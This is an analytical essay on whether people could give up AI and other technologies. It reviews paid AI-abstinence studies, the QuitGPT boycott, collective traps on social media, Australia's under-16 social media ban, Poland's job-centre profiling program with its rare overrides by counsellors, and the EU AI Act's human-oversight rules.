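If the developer mixes enough fixed reference data into every round, the loop settles on a single outcome wherever it began. This solves the problem of early accidents, but someone has to choose the reference data, and that choice helps determine what people end up wanting. Wei and colleagues offer a method for choosing data that keeps a specified level of variety at the lowest cost, but they leave open who should set that level. They tested their results on image generators and on GPT-2, a text model from 2019. They assumed the drift in preferences and did not observe it in real people.

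## Paying people to stop using AI

Whether or not chatbots have changed what people want, researchers can measure how much people want chatbots now by offering them money to go without. A team of economists has made such offers to American users in surveys since late 2024. In 2026 another team paid several hundred people to stop using AI and checked what they did after the payments ended.

### The price of a month without chatbots

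Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American adults who already used generative AI, 1,491 in July 2025 and 2,000 in March 2026. They estimated these users' willingness to accept, meaning the smallest payment for which a person would give up tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month. Between the two surveys the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 and the median from $3.40 to $11.40, though the paper also gives the 2025 median as $2.27.

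Each person saw one amount, which the team drew at random from seven between $1 and $500, and said yes or no to giving up AI for a month in return. The team then fitted a curve to the answers, in which the probability of accepting p dollars is 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p)). The constants α and β are estimated from the data, and β sets how quickly acceptance rises with the amount offered. The median is e^(−α/β), the amount at which half of users would accept. The mean is the area, from $0 to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who would refuse each amount.

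The mean is about eleven times the median because a minority of users want a lot of money to stop. Suppose ten people would stop for $1, $1, $2, $5, $10, $13, $63, $150, $500 and $500. Their median price is $11.50 and their mean is $124.50, close to the 2026 results. Six of them would stop for less than $15, and the two who want the most account for $1,000 of the $1,245 total.

Of the people offered $500, 12% refused. The calculation treats them as if they would have accepted exactly $500, so they account for about $60 of the mean, and the true mean is higher if some of them would have wanted thousands. But the curve overstates the size of this group: the published mean and median imply that it has about 18% of users refusing $500. The mean therefore depends a good deal on how the team drew the top of the curve. The median is less sensitive to this, and it implies that half of American chatbot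 users would give up chatbots for a month for roughly the price of lunch.

### What a price leaves out

The price someone would accept to stop using AI is not a reliable sign of how dependent they are on it. A translator who saves ten hours a month with AI and earns $50 an hour would lose money by stopping for less than $500 a month, though she could go back to working by hand whenever that paid better. A man who hates how much he talks to a chatbot might gladly accept $10 to stop for a month and then fail to do it. The price combines how useful AI is to someone, how much they enjoy it and how unpleasant going without it would be. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list "digital addiction" among the possible harms that their estimates leave out.

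Frequency of use predicted the price best. After adjusting for other differences, regular users had a median price about $37 higher than infrequent users. Using AI at work added about $9 and having a paid subscription about $3. People who used AI to find information or for technical help were 6 or 7 percentage points less likely to accept a given offer. Using it for chat, relationships or games made a smaller difference of about 4 points, which could be due to chance. So there is little sign that the people who need the most money to stop are mainly those who have become fond of an AI companion.

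The offers were also hypothetical. The questionnaire asked about giving up "any AI tool like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot", which some people may have taken to mean giving up only one of them.

The trend is harder to dismiss. The median was about 50 cents in a smaller survey of 502 people in late 2024, and it rose more than twentyfold in about 15 months. Habit formation, in which use today raises the desire for use tomorrow, would produce such a rise, but so would better chatbots. The team finds the rise unsurprising given how much the models had improved. Because each survey questioned different people, the results can't show whether any one person's price went up, or why.

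### Two weeks without AI, for $80

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid people to stop using AI assistants, borrowing a design from experiments that paid people to leave social media. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop for either two weeks or one day, and both groups answered the same surveys throughout. Those who complied earned money at a rate of $40 a week, or $80 for the two-week group and $5.71 for the one-day group, plus a fee for the surveys.

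A Chrome extension blocked the web addresses of 36 AI services. It also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those held on a phone. Someone who used another chatbot on a phone could have gone undetected unless they reported it in a survey.

Experiments that pay people to stop using AI provide the least evidence about those who least want to stop. This one excluded people who would have refused the money. The team screened 7,900 users and admitted only those who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, had Chrome as their main browser and would accept $40 a week to abstain. The paper reports that 2,895 were willing to accept, but does not separate people who turned the money down from people who failed another condition. Of the 1,250 who met every condition and received an invitation, about half took part. The payment works out to around $170 for a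 month without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve that implies about a quarter of AI users would turn that down, and the share is probably higher among those who use it every day. METR had the same problem with developers who stayed out of its second trial.

Most people who did take part managed to stop. Among those who answered the final survey, 81% of the two-week group kept to the rules completely, compared with 92% of the one-day group. Of everyone originally assigned to two weeks, including those who dropped out, about 70% are known to have finished without a lapse. At least these daily users, then, were able to go two weeks without AI.

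Their social lives improved slightly. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, enough to move an average person to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported. The trial found no significant effect on mood, general wellbeing or hours worked. When the team asked them how their social interactions had changed, 42% described little or no change and 42% described an improvement. About 8% mentioned asking people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as a recipe from a relative.

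These people mostly used AI for practical tasks. The effect was larger among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but was unrelated to how many minutes a day they used it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so long-standing users have more to rearrange when they stop using it. People who signed up early may also differ in other ways.

### After the block came off

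After the two weeks, people went back to using AI, though perhaps less than before. In a survey two weeks later, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the one-day group. They were also still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations, and felt more competent and more in charge of their own lives. Those last two differences had not been significant when the trial ended.

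The usage records are less encouraging. Of the 442 people who answered this last survey, 326 shared data from their ChatGPT accounts. Those in the two-week group had spent about 68 fewer minutes on ChatGPT than in the two weeks before the trial, or about five fewer minutes a day. Their changes in minutes, messages and sessions did not differ significantly from those in the one-day group.

People may have overstated how much they had cut back, since the researchers had just paid them to abstain. They may also have cut back on other AI services, which the records didn't cover. But the records are too noisy to settle this. The estimated effect on time spent was a fall of 0.11 standard deviations, give or take nearly 0.9 (calculated from the p-value). That range includes both no change and a fall as large as the one people reported.

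A two-week break from ChatGPT probably weakened the habit somewhat for some people but did not end it. People's continued use is weak evidence that they had lost the will to stop. Someone who felt a little less lonely without ChatGPT but took longer to do their work could reasonably accept being slightly lonelier in order to work faster. Nearly half of the two-week group noticed no clear social benefit, so they lacked that reason to stay away. The people to worry about would be those who noticed that they were better off and wanted to use AI less, but soon used it as much as before. The published averages cannot show how many there were.

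The lasting drop in loneliness may also be overstated, because almost 30% of participants did not answer the last survey, and those who felt they had gained from the trial may have been more likely to reply. A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants, but the company had no role in the study's design or analysis.

### Four days at work without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small study in South Korea, looks more closely at what going without AI is like for people who depend on it for their work. The researchers recruited 11 people who used language models often and scored highly on a questionnaire about dependence. Most were students, and the others included a junior developer, a DJ, a content creator and an English tutor. They were asked to avoid language models for four working days, write a diary entry whenever they felt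 the urge to use one, and do an interview afterwards. Each received about $48. The researchers left one person out of the analysis for not following the rules.

The remaining ten found it uncomfortable. Searching the web with keywords felt laborious, and tasks took longer than they had expected. Several were reluctant to ask for help, because Koreans have a mocking name, "finger prince" or "finger princess", for someone who asks about things they could easily look up. Some lowered their standards. A graduate student who always had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor decided that they did not need to be perfect.

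Going without AI also had benefits. People understood their work better when they had to do the reasoning themselves, and they felt more ownership of the results. Some came to see which skills mattered to them. The same graduate student concluded that she was a researcher rather than a developer and didn't need to learn to code without AI. This was sensible delegation, because she had considered the loss and accepted it.

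An undergraduate in the study is closer to having lost the wish to go back. She had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT, doubted that she could, and would not have joined the study if she had had one during those four days. "I don't think I really have the will to learn it either," she told the researchers, because ChatGPT helped her so well. She had never acquired the skill, so going back would mean starting something new, and a payment for a few days' abstinence would not make that worthwhile. Her case is not preference inversion, since she was open about what she could not do.

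Some people coped by waiting. One admitted putting tasks off and planned to start them now that the study was over. People can only do this when they know the break will end, so short trials probably understate how hard it would be to give up AI for good. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a similar point about their survey, noting that people might want more than twelve times the monthly price to go without for a year.

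The study had ten participants, all heavy users from one country, and no comparison group, so it cannot show how common any of this is. The researchers chose them because they were dependent, and asking them to record every urge may have made the urges more noticeable. The researchers did not check how participants used AI afterwards.

### A boycott that sent people to other chatbots

Some people have tried to stop using AI without being paid to. QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to delete ChatGPT, grew quickly at the end of February 2026. Anthropic had lost a contract with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which had similar limits according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The campaigners called the deal corrupt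 and did not trust the limits.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) uses estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, to describe the immediate reaction. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. The number of people using it fell by 13% that day and by another 5% on Sunday. But some of that fall may have been the usual weekend dip, and daily use was only 2% below the previous week's level. The people who deleted the app may have been a small share of its very large audience.

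QuitGPT had encouraged people to switch assistants rather than give up AI. According to Euronews (2026), it argued that many users wrongly thought ChatGPT was the only good assistant, and it recommended alternatives such as Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and some smaller services with stronger privacy. Many people seem to have taken the advice, or at least added a second chatbot. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time. By June, the number of consumers paying for Claude had risen 75% since January, according to card data in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

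People who added a new chatbot generally kept using their old one. Varghese (2026) reports in *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* that Americans who installed Claude in the first quarter of 2026 were spending only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later. In a small survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), fewer than one in five respondents used only one AI platform.

Subscriptions show the same thing over a longer period. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows 2,439 Americans who were paying for both services at the end of December 2025. Six months later, about 68% still paid for both, 25% paid only for Claude, 5% paid only for ChatGPT and about 3% paid for neither. The analysis may have missed some cancellations, and it covers people keen enough to buy two subscriptions, but most of those who left one service kept paying for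 the other.

Total use kept growing. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people worldwide would spend 36 billion hours in generative AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from 17.2 billion a year earlier. ChatGPT's share of the audience fell below half in March, but its app passed a billion monthly users in May. QuitGPT was still recruiting in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as youth-led.

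Judging by the figures, the boycott moved people between providers and did not reduce the use of AI. Some boycotters may have given up AI altogether, but the totals are too large to show it. Most supporters were objecting to one company, so the figures don't show that they could not do without AI. A good many left that company within days, which was easier because a comparable product was free to download.

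### Who would refuse

In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 51% of American adults did not use chatbots at all, so they had none to give up. The survey found that 24% used them every day and 4% almost constantly.

Most people who do use AI are not very attached to it. Half would apparently stop for a month for about $11, and most of the daily users whom Zhao and colleagues paid $40 a week stopped for two weeks. If 12% of users would turn down $500, that is about 6% of American adults, assuming that people who answer online surveys resemble other users. Those who would refuse are more likely to use AI regularly and at work. They probably include many programmers and other technical workers, given how much those in METR's survey said they would give up to keep AI.

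For most of this minority, the most likely reason is that stopping would take too much of their time or money. That can still become a lasting obstacle for someone like the Korean undergraduate, who has used AI from the start and has no older way of working to return to. Each year's new students will add more such people, and the median price has been rising, so estimates from early 2026 may already be too low.

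The researchers also made every offer to individuals, while everyone around them kept using chatbots. One of the Korean graduate students had a professor who told him to use a language model to get his paperwork over with, and another had come to believe that anyone who abstains is "the only one losing out". Students like these might ask for much less money to stop if their whole laboratory stopped with them.

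## Social media users who would prefer that everyone left

Economists have studied what people would want if everyone around them stopped too, though for social media, which is older and better studied than AI chatbots. In the summer of 2023, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed American college students about giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks (*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, *American Economic Review*, 2025). The average user wanted about $50 to leave while others stayed, but would have paid for all participants at their university, themselves included, to leave.

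### Leaving alone and leaving together

The researchers asked 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users to consider three situations. In the first, the respondent would leave while everyone else stayed. In the second, the researchers would also offer the other participating students at the university money to leave. In the third, all the participating students, including the respondent, would leave.

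| | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if the others had also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share wanting a payment to leave alone | 92% | 86% |
| Share who would give up money for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Opinion was divided, especially about Instagram, where the median user still wanted to be paid about $10 to accept a shared break. People who did not use TikTok were more in favor of a break for everyone than its users were, and 83% of these non-users would have paid for one.

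Together, the TikTok averages explain why users stay. If a campus where nobody uses TikTok is worth $0 to a student, the average from the third situation implies that using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. Leaving alone is worth −$79, which is $55 less. The average from the second situation implies that using TikTok after the others have left is worth about $39.

| | Other students use TikTok | Other students leave |
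| --- | --- | --- |
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| She stays off it | −$79 | $0 |

Each student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, but if they all use it, each ends up at −$24 instead of $0. This prisoner's dilemma is harder to solve than a case where students would leave an app if their classmates did, because here each student would be tempted to return as soon as the others had left. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore doubt that helping students leave at the same time would be enough. They suggest that some students may enjoy being among the few on campus who still have access.

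Individual students differ from the average. Without being paid, only 8% of TikTok users would have left on their own, but about 28% would have left if the others had been asked to leave too.

### How the team kept the answers honest

People asked by a researcher to name a price may exaggerate, either to bargain or because their answer has no consequences. The team therefore told students that a computer would draw an offer at random, and that a student chosen for the study would get the offer only if it was higher than her price. Suppose a student would leave for $50. If she asks for $90 and the computer draws $70, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she asks for $20 and it draws $30, she gets an offer that is too low. Her price determines whether she gets an offer but not how large it is, so she does best by telling the truth. The researchers also said they would check profiles and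 ask for screenshots of app use.

For the shared break, they told students that one student, chosen at random, would decide for everybody. Students first chose between everyone leaving and everyone staying, with no money involved. Those who chose leaving then chose again, this time with a sum of money for themselves if everyone stayed. A student who turned down $20 so that everyone would leave was in effect paying $20 for the break. If the deciding student went back to the app early, the break would end for everyone and she would lose any payment.

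The shared break never happened. The researchers had promised to run it at any university where two-thirds of students signed up, and none reached that threshold. This was predictable because the panel they recruited from included on average about 7% of undergraduates at these colleges. They concede that their wording may come close to deception. But students in the Instagram and maps surveys put the chance of a shared break at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely did not value the platforms more. The answers were probably sincere, although nobody has observed how students feel after a month without TikTok on campus.

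The sample is a larger problem, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who declined probably valued the platforms more. Still, 39% of the Instagram users who declined said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who took part.

Asked the same question, a much smaller share of TikTok users, 33%, would prefer a world without the platform, although 60% would have paid for a month's break across campus. Some people may favor a pause but not abolition, so the share of users who feel trapped depends a good deal on what they are asked to give up. Among users who would prefer a world without the platform, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok, according to Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*.

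### Wanting to use it less

Other users want to leave or cut down, and could do so without waiting for anybody else, but don't manage it. In *Digital addiction*, a brief for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) summarise an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on each person's phone recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

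The experiment separated habit formation from self-control problems, which look alike to an observer. A self-control problem is a gap between what people plan to do and what they later do. A keen runner has a habit but no self-control problem, because she is glad to keep running.

To measure habit, the team paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction had therefore lasted without payment, as one would expect if using less had weakened the habit.

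To measure self-control, the team gave other participants a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps, without paying them to use it. Someone who always sticks to her plans has no use for such a tool, but 89% of the people offered it set limits. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, and on average they would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

Before the experiment, nearly a quarter of participants had expressed interest in setting limits, and about 42% had not wanted to change how much they used their phones. The 89% who set limits must therefore include some people who were content with their phone use, and who perhaps set them out of curiosity or because the researchers walked them through it. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool alone would have had a smaller effect. Still, most phones and platforms already offer time limits that few people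 use, partly because they are buried in settings menus. People who would have ignored a menu set limits when somebody offered them directly, so lack of interest was not the main reason the limits went unused.

Using the results in an economic model, the team estimated that people would spend 31% less time on social media, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. Weak self-control added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. More than two-thirds of use would remain without self-control problems, and many people may simply have liked what they were doing. The team recruited participants through Facebook advertisements and ran the experiment during the pandemic, before short videos became so dominant, so the share today could be quite different.

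People who wish everyone would leave and people who wish they could stop need different help. A time limit does little for a student who is afraid of missing out, and a shared break does not help an adult who scrolls at midnight after her friends have gone to bed. But the two problems can make each other worse, as Allcott and colleagues point out. One person's excessive use makes staying away less attractive to others, whose own habits then grow.

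### Australia's minimum age

Australia has gone further than offering people a way to leave together. A 2024 law bars children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms. It took effect on 10 December 2025, and by November 2026 it covered ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Messaging services such as WhatsApp are exempt. The companies must take reasonable steps to keep children out, and neither children nor parents face penalties.

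A legislature thus reversed part of a change that had been under way for well over a decade. Most of the people who wanted the reversal did not have to live with it, since adult voters kept their own accounts. The law is good evidence that a society can keep the will to reverse a technology for its children, but weaker evidence that it would do so for itself. It has encouraged other countries, including Britain, France, Spain and Norway, to move towards similar laws.

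The measured results are modest. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026). The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Half of the children who still had accounts said that a platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study* (2026) reports that most children were using social media as often as before and that their parents knew less about it.

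Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) describes an independent study of 408 adolescents with similar findings. Three months after the ban began, more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or those of friends and relatives.

The government blames the companies. It says they have removed more than five million accounts but are not doing enough, and in June it announced that it would double the maximum fine from A$49.5 million, AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports. By October, eSafety's guidance listed the maximum as A$109.2 million. The regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It has to show that a company's precautions were inadequate, not just that children got past them.

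Weak age checks let children stay on social media, and *Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of their desire to stay to other children. About one in four 14- and 15-year-olds was complying, while teenagers said they would stop only if roughly two-thirds of their peers did. If those answers are right, compliance has a tipping point, below which teenagers who leave find themselves alone and drift back, and above which each one who leaves gives others a reason to follow. The researchers expect compliance to fall, especially as teenagers regard those who obey as less popular. They recommend adding incentives and trying to change social norms. Bursztyn has a commercial interest in that kind of remedy because he runs Nomo, a company that organises shared breaks from social media.

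The Australian teenagers seem more willing to follow their peers off the platforms than the American students, most of whom wanted money to leave even if the others had been asked to go. But the teenagers were only saying what they would do if their friends stopped, and the two-thirds figure is an average of guesses. eSafety's evaluation will follow more than 4,000 children and families for two years, which should show whether compliance gradually falls as the theory predicts.

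Critics object to more than poor enforcement. In November 2026 the High Court heard challenges from Reddit and from the Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, which both argue that the law restricts political communication. Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out" (AsiaOne, *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court*, 2026). The mother of a teenage former plaintiff told reporters she feared what social media does to young people, but said a ban would leave them ignorant of its dangers (McGuirk, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Allcott and colleagues add that many children benefit from social media, that a ban may push them towards less regulated services, and that it is unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use. The government compares the law to a minimum drinking age. That is an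 answer to the complaint that some children get round the law, but the harm from alcohol is much better established.

### From social media to AI

Much of what keeps students on TikTok is social. For comparison, Bursztyn and colleagues asked 272 users of navigation apps such as Google Maps the same questions. These users still valued the apps when asked about everyone giving them up, and only 5% would have preferred a world without the apps. This also makes it less likely that the students were simply expressing a dislike of technology companies.

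Many uses of AI resemble Google Maps more than Instagram. A man who asks a chatbot to plan his meals, or confides in it at night, loses nothing when his neighbours do the same and would gain little if they stopped. If he keeps using it against his better judgment, the reason is more likely to be habit or weak resolve than fear of missing out. The experiment with time limits is therefore more relevant to him, and a tool that lets him set his own limits might help him more than a rule for everyone.

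Allcott and colleagues suggest that as AI-generated posts replace those of friends on social media, people's reasons for using it may depend less on who else does. That would weaken the trap, but people could still use it out of habit. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots. But few children left the platforms, so this is weak evidence about whether a stricter ban would lead them to use chatbots instead.

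Competition can make one person's use of AI depend on whether others use it. A student who writes her own essays may get lower marks than classmates who don't, so she might gladly accept a ban on chatbots that covered the whole class. Offers made to one student at a time would not reveal that preference. Researchers could look for it inexpensively by asking students what they would pay for their whole course to go without chatbots for a term.

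The same problem may be more serious for firms and states. Two law firms might each believe that AI drafting is making their trainees less able, but keep using it because the other would undercut its fees if it stopped. Both could support a rule limiting it, though neither would give it up first. Their spending on the software would make both look satisfied with it. This is conjecture, since nobody has measured what firms would pay for their rivals to stop, and many may not want them to. But if the problem exists, a national legislature could bind both firms, and inspecting law offices should be easier than checking the age of every teenager with a phone.

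A legislature cannot do that for firms abroad or for foreign armies. A government that wanted to withdraw AI from its military planning would need rival governments to do the same, and a way to check that they had. Australia's parliament had authority over every platform operating in the country and still could not get most children to leave. Governments trying to pull back together would have no such authority over one another.

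## Officials who could overrule a computer's decision

An official with the power to overrule a computer can set aside its output in a single case without waiting for anyone else to act first. This is known as an override. Staff at Poland's job centres had this power from 2014 to 2019, while a computer program sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. In the scheme's early period, for which figures exist, staff overrode the program in about one case in 170.

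### Sorting the unemployed

The program used 24 questions to score people on their distance from the labour market and their readiness to work. Eight of the answers came from records the job centre already held, such as age, education and length of unemployment. A client counsellor asked the remaining questions and picked the closest answer to each from a fixed list.

The scores put each person in one of three profiles. Profile I was for people who could largely find work by themselves, and profile II gave access to the widest range of help. Profile III was for people furthest from work. It gave access to only a few special programmes, which job centres seldom ran, so people in it could expect very little help. The German research institute HIIG reports that 2% of Poland's registered unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

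Counsellors could change the profile before approving it, and the law treated the final decision as theirs. According to a 2015 labour ministry letter cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. Tarkowski's *Poland* also gives the official figure as less than 1%.

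The two percentages are consistent because each counsellor handled so many people. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor, and 0.58% of 234 is about 1.4. A counsellor could have overruled the computer once or twice and still accepted more than 99% of its results.

### Why counsellors left the result alone

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, sociologists at the University of Warsaw, attribute the reluctance partly to paperwork. Accepting the computer's result required no explanation, but a counsellor who changed a profile had to spend time typing a justification, which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a warning that it recorded every change.

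Counsellors had little time to spare. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. One short-staffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day, for about seven minutes each.

Of the five reasons for leaving an option unused, cost fits best. But the burden of an override fell on the counsellor, while the jobseeker bore the consequences of a wrong profile. Jobseekers had no separate right of appeal, and some of those the sociologists interviewed did not know which profile they were in, or even that profiles existed. So the people with the strongest reason to object often could not ask for an override.

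It is less clear that counsellors trusted the program. The sociologists do not list trust among the reasons. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many staff treated the computer as the "ultimate decision maker", while others used its result as one part of a broader assessment. Staff who always accept the computer's result may believe it, or they may want to avoid an inspection.

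Some counsellors also had reasons to be content with the result. One told the sociologists it was "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of people in profile III. She could keep their appointments short and spend the time on people she thought she could help. Job centres with better results received extra money that they could pay out as bonuses, which also gave staff a reason to focus on the most promising cases. The counsellor's satisfaction does not show that the program had changed what she wanted, since overworked staff may well have wished for fewer difficult cases long before 2014.

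The ministry's training manual gave counsellors a rather narrow reason to step in: they could change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. The ministry worried that jobseekers would lie to qualify for help, so it presented the override partly as a way to prevent cheating. A counsellor who thought the program had been too harsh could still change the result, but the manual's example did not encourage her to.

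### Influence before the score

Counsellors could also influence the profile without overriding anything, by how they asked questions and entered answers. Jobseekers did not see the lists of possible answers, and the ministry advised counsellors to keep them hidden.

For one question, counsellors chose from 22 reasons why the person found it hard to take up work, but the list did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the main problem seemed to be the lack of a registered address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it seemed to be hygiene. Others looked for a related difficulty on the list, such as poor health. Some made sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

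Conditional answers caused similar trouble. Someone might agree to commute three hours a day if the pay were good enough, and the counsellor had to decide within seconds whether that counted as readiness to commute.

The figure of 0.58% therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the results, because a counsellor who had already steered the answers towards the profile she thought right had no reason to override it. But this influence did not amount to oversight, since some of it came from haste or guesswork and nobody could inspect it. The software recorded the ticked answer but not what the person had said.

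### How outsiders ended the scheme

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published a critical report in October 2015. It drew on statistics from 100 job centres and interviews with officials and unemployed people, and called for a right of appeal. The ministry had refused to publish the scoring rules, but the foundation obtained them after an administrative court ruled in 2016 that they were public information.

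In December of that year, the Polish Ombudsman (2016), an independent official who defends citizens' rights, asked the Polish Constitutional Tribunal to review the scheme. In *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), the Tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that had allowed the minister to set the profiling rules by regulation. The judges found that it breached constitutional requirements on personal data and on what a regulation may contain. They let the provision stay in force for another 12 months.

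The ombudsman lost the argument most relevant to oversight, that the constitution required a separate appeal against a profile. However, the Tribunal did notify parliament and the minister of gaps in the procedure, including on requests to change a profile. The scheme ended because its rules were in the wrong kind of legal document, not because counsellors had deferred to a computer. If the ministry had put the rules in a statute in 2014, the scheme might have survived.

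The government could have written such a statute after the ruling, but it chose to abolish profiling. In its reasons for the bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, it also cited a 2016 survey of 327 job centres. Of these centres, 44.6% said profiling did not help them direct aid better, and another 21.4% found it hard to say. About 54% considered the system too inflexible, and 80% wanted the rules changed. GISWatch reports the 44.6% as the share of staff who found the tool useless, but the respondents were job centres, and the question was only whether profiling helped them direct aid better.

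The state audit office had also found that, in most of the centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some questions, which could have put them in the wrong profile. Profiling ended in June 2019 after five years (Flaszyńska, 2020).

The survey suggests that job-centre staff still wanted to reverse the change. Most centres wanted different rules, even though the ministry's earlier figures suggest their counsellors were accepting nearly every profile. Managers may have answered for the centres, so the replies don't necessarily reflect what counsellors thought. Complaining in a survey took a few minutes and carried no risk, while each override meant extra work and a permanent record. An override also could not fix the main complaint, that each profile came with a fixed list of permitted help, because it only moved one person from one list to another.

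Campaigners, an ombudsman and judges brought about the reversal, though none of them could change anyone's profile. They depended on access to the scoring rules and on a court that could strike down a law.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

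These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment published on 24 July, nine days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some decisions about public benefits. Systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

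The Polish program added up fixed scores, so it might have been too simple to count as AI under the Act. If it did count, it would have met part of Article 14, because counsellors could override any result. It would have done worse on the part about over-reliance, because it warned counsellors only about the consequences of disagreeing with the computer.

Article 14 is mainly about how developers design a system, but design was only part of the problem in Poland. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four influences on how well frontline staff oversee an algorithm: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself. A developer can remove a discouraging warning from the screen, but it can't reduce a caseload of 234 people or stop a ministry from monitoring staff.

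Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should have evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it. By that standard, the ministry would have needed to show that counsellors with five minutes per person could spot a wrong profile, not just that the software let them change it.

### Recognising a wrong answer

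An override is useful only if the official can tell when the computer is wrong. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that AI systems make this unusually hard because they rarely show signs of failing. A broken shovel looks and feels broken. Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing has spoiled a scan, and pilots train to respond to warning lights. By contrast, an AI system usually presents a bad answer in the same way as a good one. Users can't depend on its confidence score either, because small changes to the input can produce a badly wrong answer that is still rated as highly certain.

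Buijsman and colleagues cite experimental work from 2024 in which people adopted an AI system's recommendations even when they were incorrect. They also cite evidence that people sometimes trust their own judgment over a better system and do worse as a result. So urging officials to be more sceptical could replace one error with the other. Officials who lose skill by relying on a system, as the colonoscopy doctors seem to have done, may also become slower to reject its bad suggestions.

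Polish counsellors faced a similar difficulty. Once a counsellor had ticked "too much competition" for a homeless man, his profile looked like anyone else's. She knew the answer did not fit him, because she had chosen it, but a colleague who read the file later would not know this.

### A good system or an idle overseer

Officials may rarely overrule a program because it is nearly always right, in which case overruling it often would make its results worse. The Polish ministry also had a good reason to want few overrides, because critics of the earlier system had complained that staff made arbitrary decisions and that help varied from place to place. Frequent overrides could have brought those problems back.

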